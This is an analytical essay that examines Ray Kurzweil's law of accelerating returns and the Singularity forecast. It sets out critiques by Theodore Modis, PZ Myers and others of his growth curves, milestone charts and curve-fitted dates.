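# Can past trends predict technological progress? Kurzweil's accelerating returns and the "Singularity Myth" critiques

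## Kurzweil's argument and the critics who answered it

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author known for his work on speech recognition and musical synthesisers, is the most prominent advocate of the view that one can forecast when machines will match human intelligence. He puts that date at 2029. Around 2045 he expects what he calls the Singularity, a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases both dates on his law of accelerating returns, the idea that technology improves exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. Some critics reply that such growth always levels off, others that his historical evidence depends on which events he chose, and others that faster computers do not amount to minds.

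Kurzweil makes his case in four texts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) is the fullest short statement of the law. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he repeated the 2029 forecast and argued at length for 2045 as the date of the Singularity. He stands by both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

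### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's 2001 essay describes evolution as a process with positive feedback, in which the methods produced at one stage are used to create the next. Cells came first, then DNA, which recorded what had worked, and much later a species that could reason and had opposable thumbs. Kurzweil regards that species' technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He concludes that the rate of progress rises exponentially, and so do the "returns", his word for the speed, cost-effectiveness or general power of whatever is evolving. His contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) gives the example of computer design. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers that filled in many details of the next generation's design.

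In a second feedback, people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the percentage rate of growth itself goes up. Kurzweil found this in a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Price-performance, meaning how much computing a fixed sum buys, doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

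He also claims that the overall pace of innovation, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles every decade. He derives his best-known figure from this: the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic works if ten years pass at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460. A smoothly rising rate would give nearer 14,800, which hardly alters the claim. The unit is the weaker point, because anyone can measure calculations per second per dollar, but to measure a "year of progress" one must first decide what counts as an innovation and how much each one counts.

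Kurzweil has narrowed his law of accelerating returns. In 2001 he applied it to all of technology, "indeed to any true evolutionary process". By 2024 he was stating it for information technologies such as computing, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design.

### Four kinds of growth

Much of the dispute is about which curve the data follow, so the curves need exact definitions. Every row of the table starts at 1.

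| Growth | Formula | t = 0 | t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 6 | t = 8 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Double exponential | 2^(2^t − 1) | 1 | 8 | 32,768 | 9.2 × 10^18 | 5.8 × 10^76 | 9.0 × 10^307 |
| Hyperbolic | 10 / (10 − t) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | no value |
| Logistic | 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39 | 72 | 91 |

Exponential growth increases a quantity by the same percentage in every equal period. Its general formula is x(t) = x₀e^(kt), and its doubling time is constant. In double exponential growth, the percentage rate rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Its simplest form is x(t) = a^(b^t).

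Hyperbolic growth follows x(t) = C/(T − t), where T is a fixed date. In the table's example, the first doubling takes five units of time, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten units, and at t = 10 the formula requires dividing by zero. The double exponential, by contrast, has a finite value at every date, even though it can be far larger than the hyperbola before T. At t = 8 it has reached a 77-digit number, while the hyperbola has reached only 5.

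Logistic growth, the S-curve, follows x(t) = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. The growth rate is proportional both to the current value and to the distance left to the ceiling, as with a rabbit population in a fenced field. Early on, the curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential (3.9 against 4 at t = 2 in the table), but by t = 10 the exponential is eleven times higher.

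Kurzweil derives his curves from a small model. Let V be computing power per unit cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = ke^(gt)W, and W grows double exponentially. (The solution Kurzweil prints for this second case is mistaken. It reduces to an exponential in t², whose growth rate rises only by a fixed amount each year, but his assumptions do yield the double exponential he wants.) The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Without growth in spending, if V were proportional to the square of W, then dW/dt = kW², and W would grow hyperbolically, becoming infinite at a finite date. If V were proportional to the square root of W, growth would be slower than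 exponential. The model therefore shows what follows if returns to knowledge are constant, an assumption that has to be tested against data.

For the twentieth century, Kurzweil fits calculations per second per $1,000 with the formula 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). This is a double exponential: the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, and would fall below eight months by 2050. His later figures do not show the doubling time continuing to shorten. He put it at about a year in 2005 and about sixteen months in 2024. In the 2024 book he reports that a dollar bought roughly 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book appeared. Eighteen years of annual doubling would have multiplied it by about 260,000. Growth was still very fast, but it looks like a plain exponential.

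Of these curves, only the hyperbola has a point of infinite growth, and Kurzweil does not claim that progress will reach one. He wrote in 2001 and 2005 that growth rates will remain finite, though so large that they will look like a rupture to unenhanced humans. In 2024 he called the word "singularity" a metaphor, borrowed from physics for our inability to comprehend what lies beyond. The mistaken idea that the name refers to infinite growth persists in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which explains it by a function, the rate of progress, that has shot off toward infinity. Kurzweil is partly to blame, since his 2005 book illustrates the history of the word with a graph of y = 1/x, a hyperbola.

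The shape of Kurzweil's exponential curve doesn't single out 2045. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, but every stretch of an exponential is a scaled copy of the stretch before, and the "knee" where it seems to turn steep moves when someone redraws the graph on another scale. Kurzweil picks 2045 because he expects the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts objects that a billion might serve as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened, but that it is unclear why the developments he forecasts for the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. The objection seems right. Kurzweil chose the threshold, and a different one would give a different year on the same curve.

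### The argument in six premises

Laid out in order, with the conclusion as the last step, the argument runs as follows.

1. *History's turning points come faster and faster.* Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and finds the gaps between them shrinking steadily, from two billion years to fourteen.
2. *Technologies improve exponentially.* Price-performance of computing is the main case. He adds memory, DNA sequencing, communication speeds, the size of the Internet and miniaturisation.
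3. *New technologies take over when old ones saturate.* Each method follows an S-curve, but a successor starts a new one before growth stops. By his count the integrated circuit is the fifth method in computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, to end no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.
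4. *Physics leaves ample room.* Matter and energy can support only so much computation, but Kurzweil's models do not come near the limit in this century.
5. *Computing power brings intelligence.* He calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". The software is to come chiefly from reverse engineering the brain, with scanners that also improve exponentially.
6. *So the dates can be forecast.* Hardware and software together give a passed Turing test by 2029. Machines that redesign themselves then carry the acceleration on to 2045.

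Kurzweil's dates for the Singularity come from the trend in computing, despite the prominence of the milestones in premise 1. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a blogger looked at the milestone chart, on which both axes are logarithmic, and wondered why the Singularity was forty years off when the line seemed to show it was imminent. Kurzweil answered by email that it "isn't valid to extend a log-log plot"; a valid projection needs a linear time axis. The milestones are meant to show that the computing trend is part of a much older and more general pattern. If they failed to show this, Kurzweil would still have his computing data, but he would have less reason to call the pattern a law.

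Premises 2 to 5 are different because the forecast needs all of them. Kurzweil does have a good defence against errors of quantity, since exponential growth soon makes up for them. He puts the brain's capacity at 100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations per second per connection, or 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2001 he projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. If his estimate of the brain's capacity is a thousand times too low, the hardware needs about ten more doublings, which at one doubling a year delays the date by a decade. But if intelligence also requires an understanding of the brain that does not improve on the same schedule, no number of hardware doublings will supply it.

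### Modis and Myers

Theodore Modis is a physicist turned forecaster who makes predictions with S-curves and whose firm, Growth Dynamics, advises businesses. Kurzweil's 2005 book used his work as evidence, reproducing the 28 "canonical milestones" that Modis had compiled from other people's lists of turning points. That year the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked Modis and four other members of its editorial board to review the book. His contribution came out in 2006. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, lists it as "Critique of the Singularity Thesis", part of a joint review edited by R. U. Ayres. It also circulates as *The Singularity Myth* (2006). In it, Modis grants that the book is among the most serious publications on its subject, but he calls the enterprise "para-science", careless about definitions, data and uncertainties.

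In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) mainly disputes premise 2, exponential improvement. He argues that every natural growth process that looks exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He replies to the idea that new technologies take over by arguing that growth slows between successive S-curves, and that a larger S-curve bounds the whole series and eventually saturates too. He also argues that some important trends are already slowing and that societies rein in runaway growth, often without any conscious decision. He expects the rate of change to decline soon, so that the baby-boom generation will have witnessed more change than anyone before or after it.

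PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, attacks other parts of the argument. He has written several posts on Kurzweil for his blog *Pharyngula*, including "Singularly Silly Singularity". One of his objections concerns the milestones in premise 1. The blog post *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) quotes his argument that the ancestry of cows has taxonomic divisions like those Kurzweil plots for primates, so cows were "tracking along with us" for most of the chart, yet nobody thinks they were heading for a singularity.

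The other objection, to premise 5, led to a direct exchange between Kurzweil and Myers in August 2010. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) traces the exchange to a press summary of a talk Kurzweil had given at the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil had argued that reverse engineering the brain is a manageable task because the genome is relatively simple. Myers replied that the genome holds molecular tools and the rules for switching them on, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as cells interact during development, and biologists understand only a small part of that process.

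### Does progress continue, is it predictable, does a singularity follow?

People who argue about Kurzweil often treat three questions as one: whether technology will keep improving, whether it will do so on a predictable schedule, and whether that will end in a singularity. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. *The Singularity is Nonsense* argues that exponential growth looks set to continue, perhaps for a very long time, but that nobody will ever look back and say the Singularity occurred on a particular date. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that people may have built superintelligent machines a century from now, but thinks this is less likely than enthusiasts commonly suppose.

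A singularity could also occur without technology advancing at a predictable pace. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued for one in 1993, and Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, sets out Vinge's reasoning in three steps: people will at some time build computers at least as intelligent as humans, those computers will rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent, and the world will become unrecognisable as a result. Because this argument doesn't rely on a growth curve, refuting the law of accelerating returns would not refute Vinge's conclusion. Even if the law were confirmed, someone would still have to show that machines can improve themselves in the way he describes.

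Unlike sceptics about forecasting, Kurzweil and Modis both believe that a curve fitted to the past can show where technology is going, but they disagree about which curve to fit. Evidence that such extrapolation fails would therefore count against Modis's predicted slowdown as much as against Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045.

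## Do history's turning points show acceleration?

Kurzweil's main evidence that progress has sped up through all of history is a chart he calls "Countdown to Singularity". He prints two versions of it in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, along with a companion chart based on Modis's milestones. Each point is one event, such as the origin of life or the invention of the computer. According to his source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list.

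In the best-known version both axes are logarithmic, so each step along either one multiplies the years by ten. The points slope down towards the present. If turning points had come at a constant pace, the wait after each one would be the same and the points would lie on a flat line. Modis dates the first multicellular life to a billion years ago and the next milestone to 570 million years later. He dates modern physics to 1900 and the next milestone to only 50 years later. The slope is close to 45 degrees, so events ten times as recent follow one another about ten times as fast. This is the acceleration Kurzweil sees in the chart. Kurzweil (2006) remarked in a talk that on an ordinary time axis the same events look as if they had all just happened.

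Logarithmic axes also make large errors look small. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a blog post written on reading the first chapter, points out that doubling or halving a number barely moves its point. On an axis of nine powers of ten, a factor of two is about 3 percent of the length. Many of the dates are uncertain by more than that. The lists Modis collected put the control of fire anywhere from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago, and one dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, while others date it to 5,000. Errors of this size can't create a slope that runs through nine powers of ten, but they make the neatness of the line weak evidence for the trend.

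### Why the line always ends now

In a Washington Monthly post, the blogger Kevin Drum noted that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to 2005 and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil objected that the time axis of a log-log plot cannot extend into the future.

He is right about the axis, because a logarithmic scale of years ago never reaches zero. Its marks nearest the present stand for ten years, one year, five weeks, and so on. But the same property makes the chart misleading as a countdown. If the wait after an event is about half its age, an event two weeks old should have been followed by another after one week, whatever year the chart is drawn. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the graph in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was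 due in 1800.

Kurzweil's defence disposes of Drum's weekly inventions, but it also gives up any claim that the chart points to a date. As the Technology Liberation Front post observes, the title suggests there is something special about the present or the next fifty years, and the line can't show that. Kurzweil referred Drum to a different chart for projection, one showing how long devices from the telephone to the mobile phone took to reach mass use. Adoption times are at least measurable, but they cover one family of products over little more than a century and don't establish a pattern running back to the origin of life.

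### Where the milestones came from

The remaining claim, about the past, depends on who chose the events. Kurzweil knew that people suspected him of plotting only points that fitted the line. In the 2006 talk, he said he had therefore used fourteen lists by other people, most of whom were not even discussing acceleration. He conceded that the points scattered somewhat because the lists disagreed about matters such as when agriculture and language began, but said the straight line was still there.

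The lists came from Modis, who began with twenty milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. When critics objected that the choice might be biased, he looked for outside sources. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, used twelve, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History and the proceedings of a university symposium on the history of life. He added a thirteenth of his own, for a total of 302 dates. To merge the lists, he sorted the dates into time buckets that were longer for the more distant past. He chose the buckets so that each contained a single cluster, and the peak of each cluster became a "canonical" milestone.

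This procedure deserves more suspicion than it has received, because if the buckets widen logarithmically and each yields one milestone, the milestones will be roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which the chart then shows as acceleration. Modis defends the buckets by saying that he saw the clusters first, on a series of linear graphs. He may have, but 302 dates from thirteen lists can usually be clustered in more than one way.

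When Kurzweil made these data a centrepiece of his case, Modis responded by explaining how poor they were. Two of the fourteen lists Modis had by then were not independent. One came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, which Modis filled in himself, and the other consisted of Modis's own guesses. The remaining twelve lists had heavily influenced both. Some of the other material came from weak sources, such as an assignment that a biology professor had put on the Internet for his class. Most lists covered only the period that interested their compilers. Modis complained that Kurzweil checked none of this. Kurzweil then claimed fifteen independent sources by also counting the set from Modis's second article, which was the average of thirteen of the lists he already had.

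According to the appendix to the 2002 paper, Modis assigned the precise years even for Sagan's list, the only complete one that came with dates, as he did for the museum's. The twentieth century has the least support from the lists. Modis included his own list partly because the other authors had neglected that century, and the entries for 50 years ago (DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy) and 5 years ago (the Internet, the human genome) come from him alone. Because each of these clusters had only one entry, he could not calculate an error from the spread between authors, so he gave both the average error of the other milestones.

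Modis overstates his complaint when he says that all the data for the graphs in Kurzweil's first chapter are his. The notes to "Countdown to Singularity" cite papers on carbon particles in Greenland rocks more than 3.7 billion years old and on early hominid fossils from Kenya, a history of the wheel, and the Computer History Museum's timeline. That chart therefore doesn't have the faults of Modis's lists. But Kurzweil still picked its events, however well dated they are, so it remains open to the same suspicion that led him to use those lists.

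### Cows, Moon landings and the telephone

Myers's question about cows and the singularity concerns the biological part of the chart and relies on how biologists classify living things. Tracing any living species, whether human, cow or dandelion, back through its family tree leads through its genus, family, order and class, each older and broader than the one before. In chronological order, the branchings that produced these groups get closer and closer together, ending at that species.

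A good part of the chart is like this. Of the 27 dated milestones in Modis's canonical list, the nine between 54.6 million and 105,700 years ago all include a new branch or form on the way to modern humans, from the first primates to the differentiation of human DNA types. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil’s exponential mythology* similarly objects that the chart leaves out dead ends and the intelligence of dolphins, parrots and wolves because it traces the path to humans.

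Kurzweil could reply that his claim is about the leading edge of evolution, and that the human line matters because it led to technology. That is a fair answer to the question about the singularity, but the branchings still don't count as evidence. If the cow's line shows the same acceleration without leading to technology, then the acceleration of the human line up to *Homo sapiens* doesn't indicate where that line was going.

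The later entries are inventions, and it is hard to decide what counts as one event. Technology Liberation Front questions why Kurzweil enters "telephone, electricity, radio" as a single item when each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. Three separate entries, about fifteen years apart, would not fit the trend line. The post suggests that major inventions have instead come at a steady rate of one every fifteen to twenty years since the Industrial Revolution. World of Weird Things points out that the chart includes the personal computer but omits spaceflight, the Moon landing and nuclear weapons. None of these alternative lists is obviously correct, but the vertical axis is the gap between neighbouring events, so adding, merging or dropping one event changes the quantity the chart is supposed to measure.

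### A straight line without acceleration

Critics could make this kind of complaint about any list. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, a blog post from January 2006, makes a stronger argument, that the whole line results from a habit of list-makers. Suppose someone wants a timeline that covers an immense period but also includes recent events, so that readers can connect it to their own lives. An ordinary scale would squeeze everything recent into the last millimetre. The natural solution is a scale on which each tick stands for ten times as many years as the one before, with events spread about evenly along it.

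Let tᵢ be the age of one event and tᵢ₊₁ the age of the next, more recent one. Even spacing on a logarithmic ruler means that

log tᵢ − log tᵢ₊₁ = c,

with the same constant c for every pair. Then each age is a fixed fraction of the one before it, tᵢ₊₁ = r·tᵢ, where r is a number between 0 and 1. The gap between the events is

tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁ = (1 − r)·tᵢ,

so the time to the next event is proportional to the time before the present. On log-log paper that is a straight line at 45 degrees, the line in Kurzweil's chart. Nothing in the derivation refers to technology or evolution, or to anything that happened in the past.

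The model also predicts the size of the gaps. Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) reprints Modis's canonical dates, which run from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago in 26 steps. Dividing that range evenly on a logarithmic scale gives r ≈ 0.44, so each gap should be about 56 percent of the earlier event's age. The table shows the actual gaps since the invention of agriculture.

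| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 63% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Modern physics, radio, car | 100 | 50 | 50% |
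| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

All but the last of these gaps are between 41 and 63 percent of the earlier event's age. Over the full list, the median is 51 percent and every gap except the last is between 34 and 75 percent, although the ages themselves differ by a factor of two billion. The blog's author tested the same proportionality by fitting a straight line to Modis's data and got an R² of 0.7, meaning that the line accounts for 70 percent of the variation. He called that surprisingly good for such rough data.

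The exception is interesting. Even spacing would put the milestone after the transistor about 22 years before 2000, and Modis has nothing there. His last two gaps are 50 and 45 years, so on his own list the twentieth century hardly accelerated at all. He noticed this himself in 2002, writing that complexity had grown at a high but "rather constant rate" during that century. ("Complexity" in his paper is no separate measurement. He assumes that all milestones are equally important and defines the complexity each one adds as the inverse of the wait for the next.)

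If the line reflects the list-maker's standpoint, it should shift when someone makes the list at a different date. The Special Present post argues that someone living in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events for the previous century as we would for the twentieth, whereas we reduce that century to "the Reformation". Technology Liberation Front lists inventions as seen from 1906: the printing press 450 years earlier, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. The gap between each invention and the next is 30 to 60 percent of the earlier one's age in 1906, much like the gaps in Modis's list, and the gaps shrink towards 1906. Modis's canonical list covers the last five of those inventions with two entries.

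These lists were made up in 2006, so they illustrate the objection without testing it. A test would need timelines that people actually compiled in 1600 or 1906. If progress accelerated and people in 1600 applied our standards, their line would not run straight down to 1600. Modis's list has only one date between the fall of Rome and 1600, the Renaissance, so a chart made in 1600 from his events alone would stop well before its maker's lifetime. The line would reach 1600 only if people then had filled the recent centuries with events that we have since dropped. That seems likely, but neither post shows it.

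A second list of milestones by Modis provides a small test. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses 14 milestones in human history, including a new one at 2023 for artificial intelligence with big data and social media. In 2000, the latest milestone was five years old, and the gap before it equaled 90 percent of the previous milestone's age. In 2026, the latest is three years old, and the gap before it is again 90 percent. The earlier anomaly has disappeared. In the newer list, the 46 years between nuclear energy (1949) and the Internet (1995) equal 60 percent of nuclear energy's age, which is within the usual range. That percentage is lower because the age is now measured from 2026, and the anomaly has moved to the most recent gap.

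Two lists from one author are thin evidence, and genuine acceleration would also have produced a new milestone by now, but the episode shows how much is left to judgement. About twenty years after his original paper, in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis found that no new milestone had yet appeared. He expected one around 2033, possibly a cluster of achievements that included AI. In his 2026 paper, he counts AI from 2023. He may well be right that something momentous happened in between, but he had not stated a rule in advance for recognising it. He admits in the paper to the "inherent subjectivity in choosing milestones" and tries to offset it by consulting Nobel laureates and other reputable sources. As early as 2002 he wrote of his cosmic timeline that "the human point of view is all that counts", and in 2006 he referred to milestones "as we perceive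 them today".

Progress may still have accelerated. If turning points really had come faster and faster, an accurate list of them might look just like Modis's. But the derivation shows that fading memory would produce the same straight line on the chart, so the line is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Do many lists agree?

Kurzweil's fourteen lists are a good answer to the charge that he rigged the chart, because compilers such as Sagan and the museum's curators had no stake in his theory. But people share the bias of fading memory whether or not they have a theory to defend, so adding more of their lists does not remove it.

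The individual lists also agree less than the combined chart suggests. Sagan's calendar compresses 15 billion years into one year, so a day represents 41 million years and a second about 475. His events from 570 million to 41 million years ago are almost exactly 40 million years apart, or one per calendar day. From 4,800 years ago to the present, they are 400 or 500 years apart, or one per second. The events show no acceleration within either period. Modis treats this as a distortion caused by the calendar format, and he is surely right. But if equal time divisions can make the pace look constant, logarithmic divisions can just as easily make it look accelerating, and Modis does not apply the same scepticism to his own buckets.

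Other lists in his appendix also reflect their compilers' interests. The list from the symposium on the history of life has animals without backbones 600 million years ago, followed by fish, land plants and animals, coal swamps, dinosaurs and birds, and flowering plants at intervals of exactly 100 million years. A palaeoanthropologist's list has eight dates between 2.8 and 1.7 million years ago, when the first humans and stone tools appear, and only three in the next 1.5 million years. The acceleration becomes regular mainly when Modis merges lists that cover different periods, and the specialists on recent times supply the short gaps.

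Korotayev makes a better case for agreement. He studies "big history", the attempt to treat cosmic, biological and human history as a single story, and he compared Modis's milestones with a list that Alexander Panov had compiled independently in Moscow at almost the same time. Modis and Panov had no source in common. Of Panov's thirty references, eighteen were Russian works and nine were translations into Russian. Yet nearly the same curve fits both lists, and in each the wait for the next event is roughly half the time remaining until a date in the late 2020s. Korotayev says he seriously doubted such lists, and had many complaints about their events and dates, until he saw how closely the two curves matched. He concluded that a real regularity must lie behind them.

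His own comparison gives grounds for a different conclusion, that the similar spacing comes from the way people write such lists. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has about the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago he finds the correlation between them "really weak", with Modis listing flowering plants and the first orangutan, and Panov listing the start of the Mesozoic and the standardised stone tools of the Acheulean period. If both had detected the same real turning points, one would expect them to agree on the events as well as the spacing. The similar rates are also unremarkable, because anyone who wants twenty to thirty entries over about nine powers of ten will end up with two or three for each. Panov also takes many of his entries from the standard periods of geology and archaeology, which Russian and Western scholars share and which become shorter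 towards the present. Some of that shortening may be real, but some surely reflects how much more evidence survives from recent times.

The earliest period also conflicts with the claim that acceleration runs through *all* of history. Korotayev (2024), who takes the milestones seriously, finds in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* that cosmic evolution slowed down for the first few billion years after the Big Bang.

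### Were there simply more people?

Population growth offers a simpler explanation than Kurzweil's for the acceleration over the last two thousand years. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), an earlier post on the blog that proposed the logarithmic ruler, plotted the rate of Modis's milestones against world population, and the two lines had the same slope. The post argues that more people produce more frequent breakthroughs, so advances that compound on one another aren't needed to explain the acceleration.

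A rough check supports a constant rate of milestones per person, but not the number in the title. Modis puts world population at about 150 million at the time of Christ and 2.5 billion in 1950. On his canonical dates, the milestones on either side of the first date are 997 years apart, and the first two after 1949 are 45 years apart. That makes about 0.7 milestones per century per billion people around the time of Christ and 0.9 after 1949, so the rate per person hardly changed while population grew seventeenfold. But the check relies on the same list of milestones and has all of its weaknesses. If people pick milestones that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timescale, the rate of milestones will also rise steeply towards the present, as population did, so a selection effect could look like an effect of population. The blog's author leans towards population as the main driver over the historical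 period, with some selection effect as well, but says he has not tested how much each contributes.

The expected pace of future milestones depends on which population figure matters. If breakthroughs depend on the number of people alive, as the post assumes, the pace will level off at a high plateau as population growth slows. Modis instead matches the pace to the number of people *added* each year, with a lag of 23 to 25 years for newborns to grow up and contribute. By his reckoning that number peaked in 1997, so the pace should soon fall, though he acknowledges that the match does not prove causation. Neither account implies Kurzweil's ever-faster sequence. At the post's stated rate, the eight billion people now alive should be producing a milestone about every six years, but Modis's latest list has only one since 1995. This is evidence against the stated rate, unless his list is missing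 some milestones.

Population is more useful as a measure in its own right, because measuring it doesn't require anyone to judge importance. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that estimates of world population from the year 1 to 1958 closely followed a hyperbola. Korotayev finds that the curve still fits up to the early 1970s. On that curve, the growth rate was about 0.1 percent a year in 1000, 0.8 percent in 1900 and 1.5 percent in 1960. This is acceleration in the strict sense, because the percentage rate itself rose, and it doesn't depend on what a list-maker remembers. Economic output would be another such measure, but historians reconstruct it for the distant past largely from population estimates, so it offers limited independent support.

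Population growth also differs from technological progress, though the two are connected because people could multiply only as they found ways to feed themselves. Korotayev regards population growth and the increasing frequency of milestones as two aspects of one process. If he is right, population growth, which is better measured, supports Kurzweil's account of the past, at least for human history. But it undercuts extending that account into the future, because population stopped following the hyperbola in the 1970s, when its growth rate began to fall.

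## Dates obtained by fitting curves to milestones

Even if the milestones are good data, someone must choose a curve to get a date from them. Forecasters working from broadly similar lists have arrived at a peak in the mid-1990s, a singularity in the 2020s and another in 2053.

### From gaps to amounts of change

Modis starts from a definition: the importance of a milestone is the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone matters more if it changes more, and also if nothing comparable follows for a long while. He then assumes that all the milestones on his list are about equally important, since he looked only for events of the highest rank. If I is this common importance and Δtᵢ the number of years from milestone i to the next, the change that milestone i introduces is

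ΔCᵢ = I / Δtᵢ.

On his list, the wheel and writing come 2,470 years before the next milestone, democracy and Buddha. With I set to 1, the wheel and writing brought a change of 1/2,470, or 0.0004. The entry for modern physics, radio and the car comes 50 years before the next one, which gives a change of 1/50, or 0.02. By this measure, that entry brought about 49 times as much change as the wheel and writing.

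Nothing in the calculation measures change directly. The figure for writing is low only because the next milestone on the list came late. Adding the first alphabet, which came roughly a thousand years after writing, would more than double the figure without any new knowledge about writing. The latest milestone has no figure until another one follows it.

### An exponential and a bell curve

Modis fits two curves to the 27 values that the 28 milestones give. He plots the values against the milestone's number on the list, because the recent ones are too crowded on an ordinary time axis for either curve to describe. One curve is an exponential, in which change grows by a factor of about 2.1 from each milestone to the next. The other, the growth rate of a logistic curve, is bell-shaped. It starts out like an exponential, flattens to a peak and then falls as steeply as it rose.

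To get dates, he solves the formula for the wait between milestones. For example, the logistic gives milestone 29 a change of 0.0223, so the wait until milestone 30 is 1/0.0223, or about 45 years.

| Milestone | Year (logistic) | Years to next | Year (exponential) | Years to next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 45 | 2009 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 2078 | 68 | 2015 | 3.1 |
| 31 | 2146 | 124 | 2018 | 1.5 |
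| 32 | 2270 | 245 | 2020 | 0.7 |
| 33 | 2515 | 500 | 2021 | 0.3 |

On the exponential curve, each wait between milestones is less than half the one before, and all the waits after 2009 add up to about twelve years. Modis calculates that by 2022 a new milestone would arrive every six days, and change would become infinite less than a year later. On the logistic curve, change peaks in the mid-1990s and the waits then lengthen.

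Modis admits that the logistic curve fits the data only "a little better" than the exponential, and he calls this and the position of the last point "weak arguments". The difference is small because the two curves are almost identical until shortly before the peak, so only the latest milestones can distinguish them. The exponential implies a wait of about 29 years after the 1950 milestone (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy), but the next milestone on the list comes 45 years later. Much of the evidence for a peak is therefore this one gap, and Modis is the only source for the dates at both ends of it.

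The slowdown after the peak is an assumption built into the curve. Because the bell is symmetrical, the forecast waits of 45, 68 and 124 years resemble the last three waits on the list, which are 45, 50 and a little over 120 years when read backwards. Modis even concludes from this symmetry that the universe will end in roughly 15 billion years, since the Big Bang was about that long ago.

### What would have counted as a milestone?

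Modis gives more weight to whether the predicted milestones occurred. In 2012 he saw no obvious candidate for the milestone the exponential had predicted for 2009. He didn't think people had simply failed to recognise it yet, because they had understood the Internet's significance as it spread and that of nuclear energy long before anyone produced it. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first published in a journal in 2022), Modis reports that, according to the exponential, five milestones should have occurred, but none had.

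The exponential has clearly failed, since no reasonable definition of a milestone would produce one every six days in 2022. But its first few dates are harder to judge. A defender could match the smartphone to 2009, or CRISPR gene editing, which arrived in 2012, to 2015. Nobody had set a criterion beforehand for deciding whether these count as milestones. Testing the logistic also requires such a criterion, because it predicts no milestones between 1995 and 2033.

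Modis came across this difficulty when someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook was, or even the Internet. As an afterthought, playing devil's advocate, he conceded that fading memory of the distant past would be enough to explain the exponential pattern. That explanation would damage his own forecast as much as Kurzweil's, because he fitted his predicted peak to the same pattern.

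Modis also describes the coming milestones loosely. The cluster he expects around 2033 might include AI, robotics, nanotechnology, bioengineering and a human mission to Mars, and for 2078 he suggests teleportation or the creation of life. He also mentions two future milestones that Paul Boyer had proposed without dates: human activities devastate species and the environment, and then humans disappear. He thinks some scientists would find these more likely for 2033 and 2078 than a singularity. The forecast for 2033 will be hard to prove wrong if either a Mars landing or an ecological disaster would confirm it.

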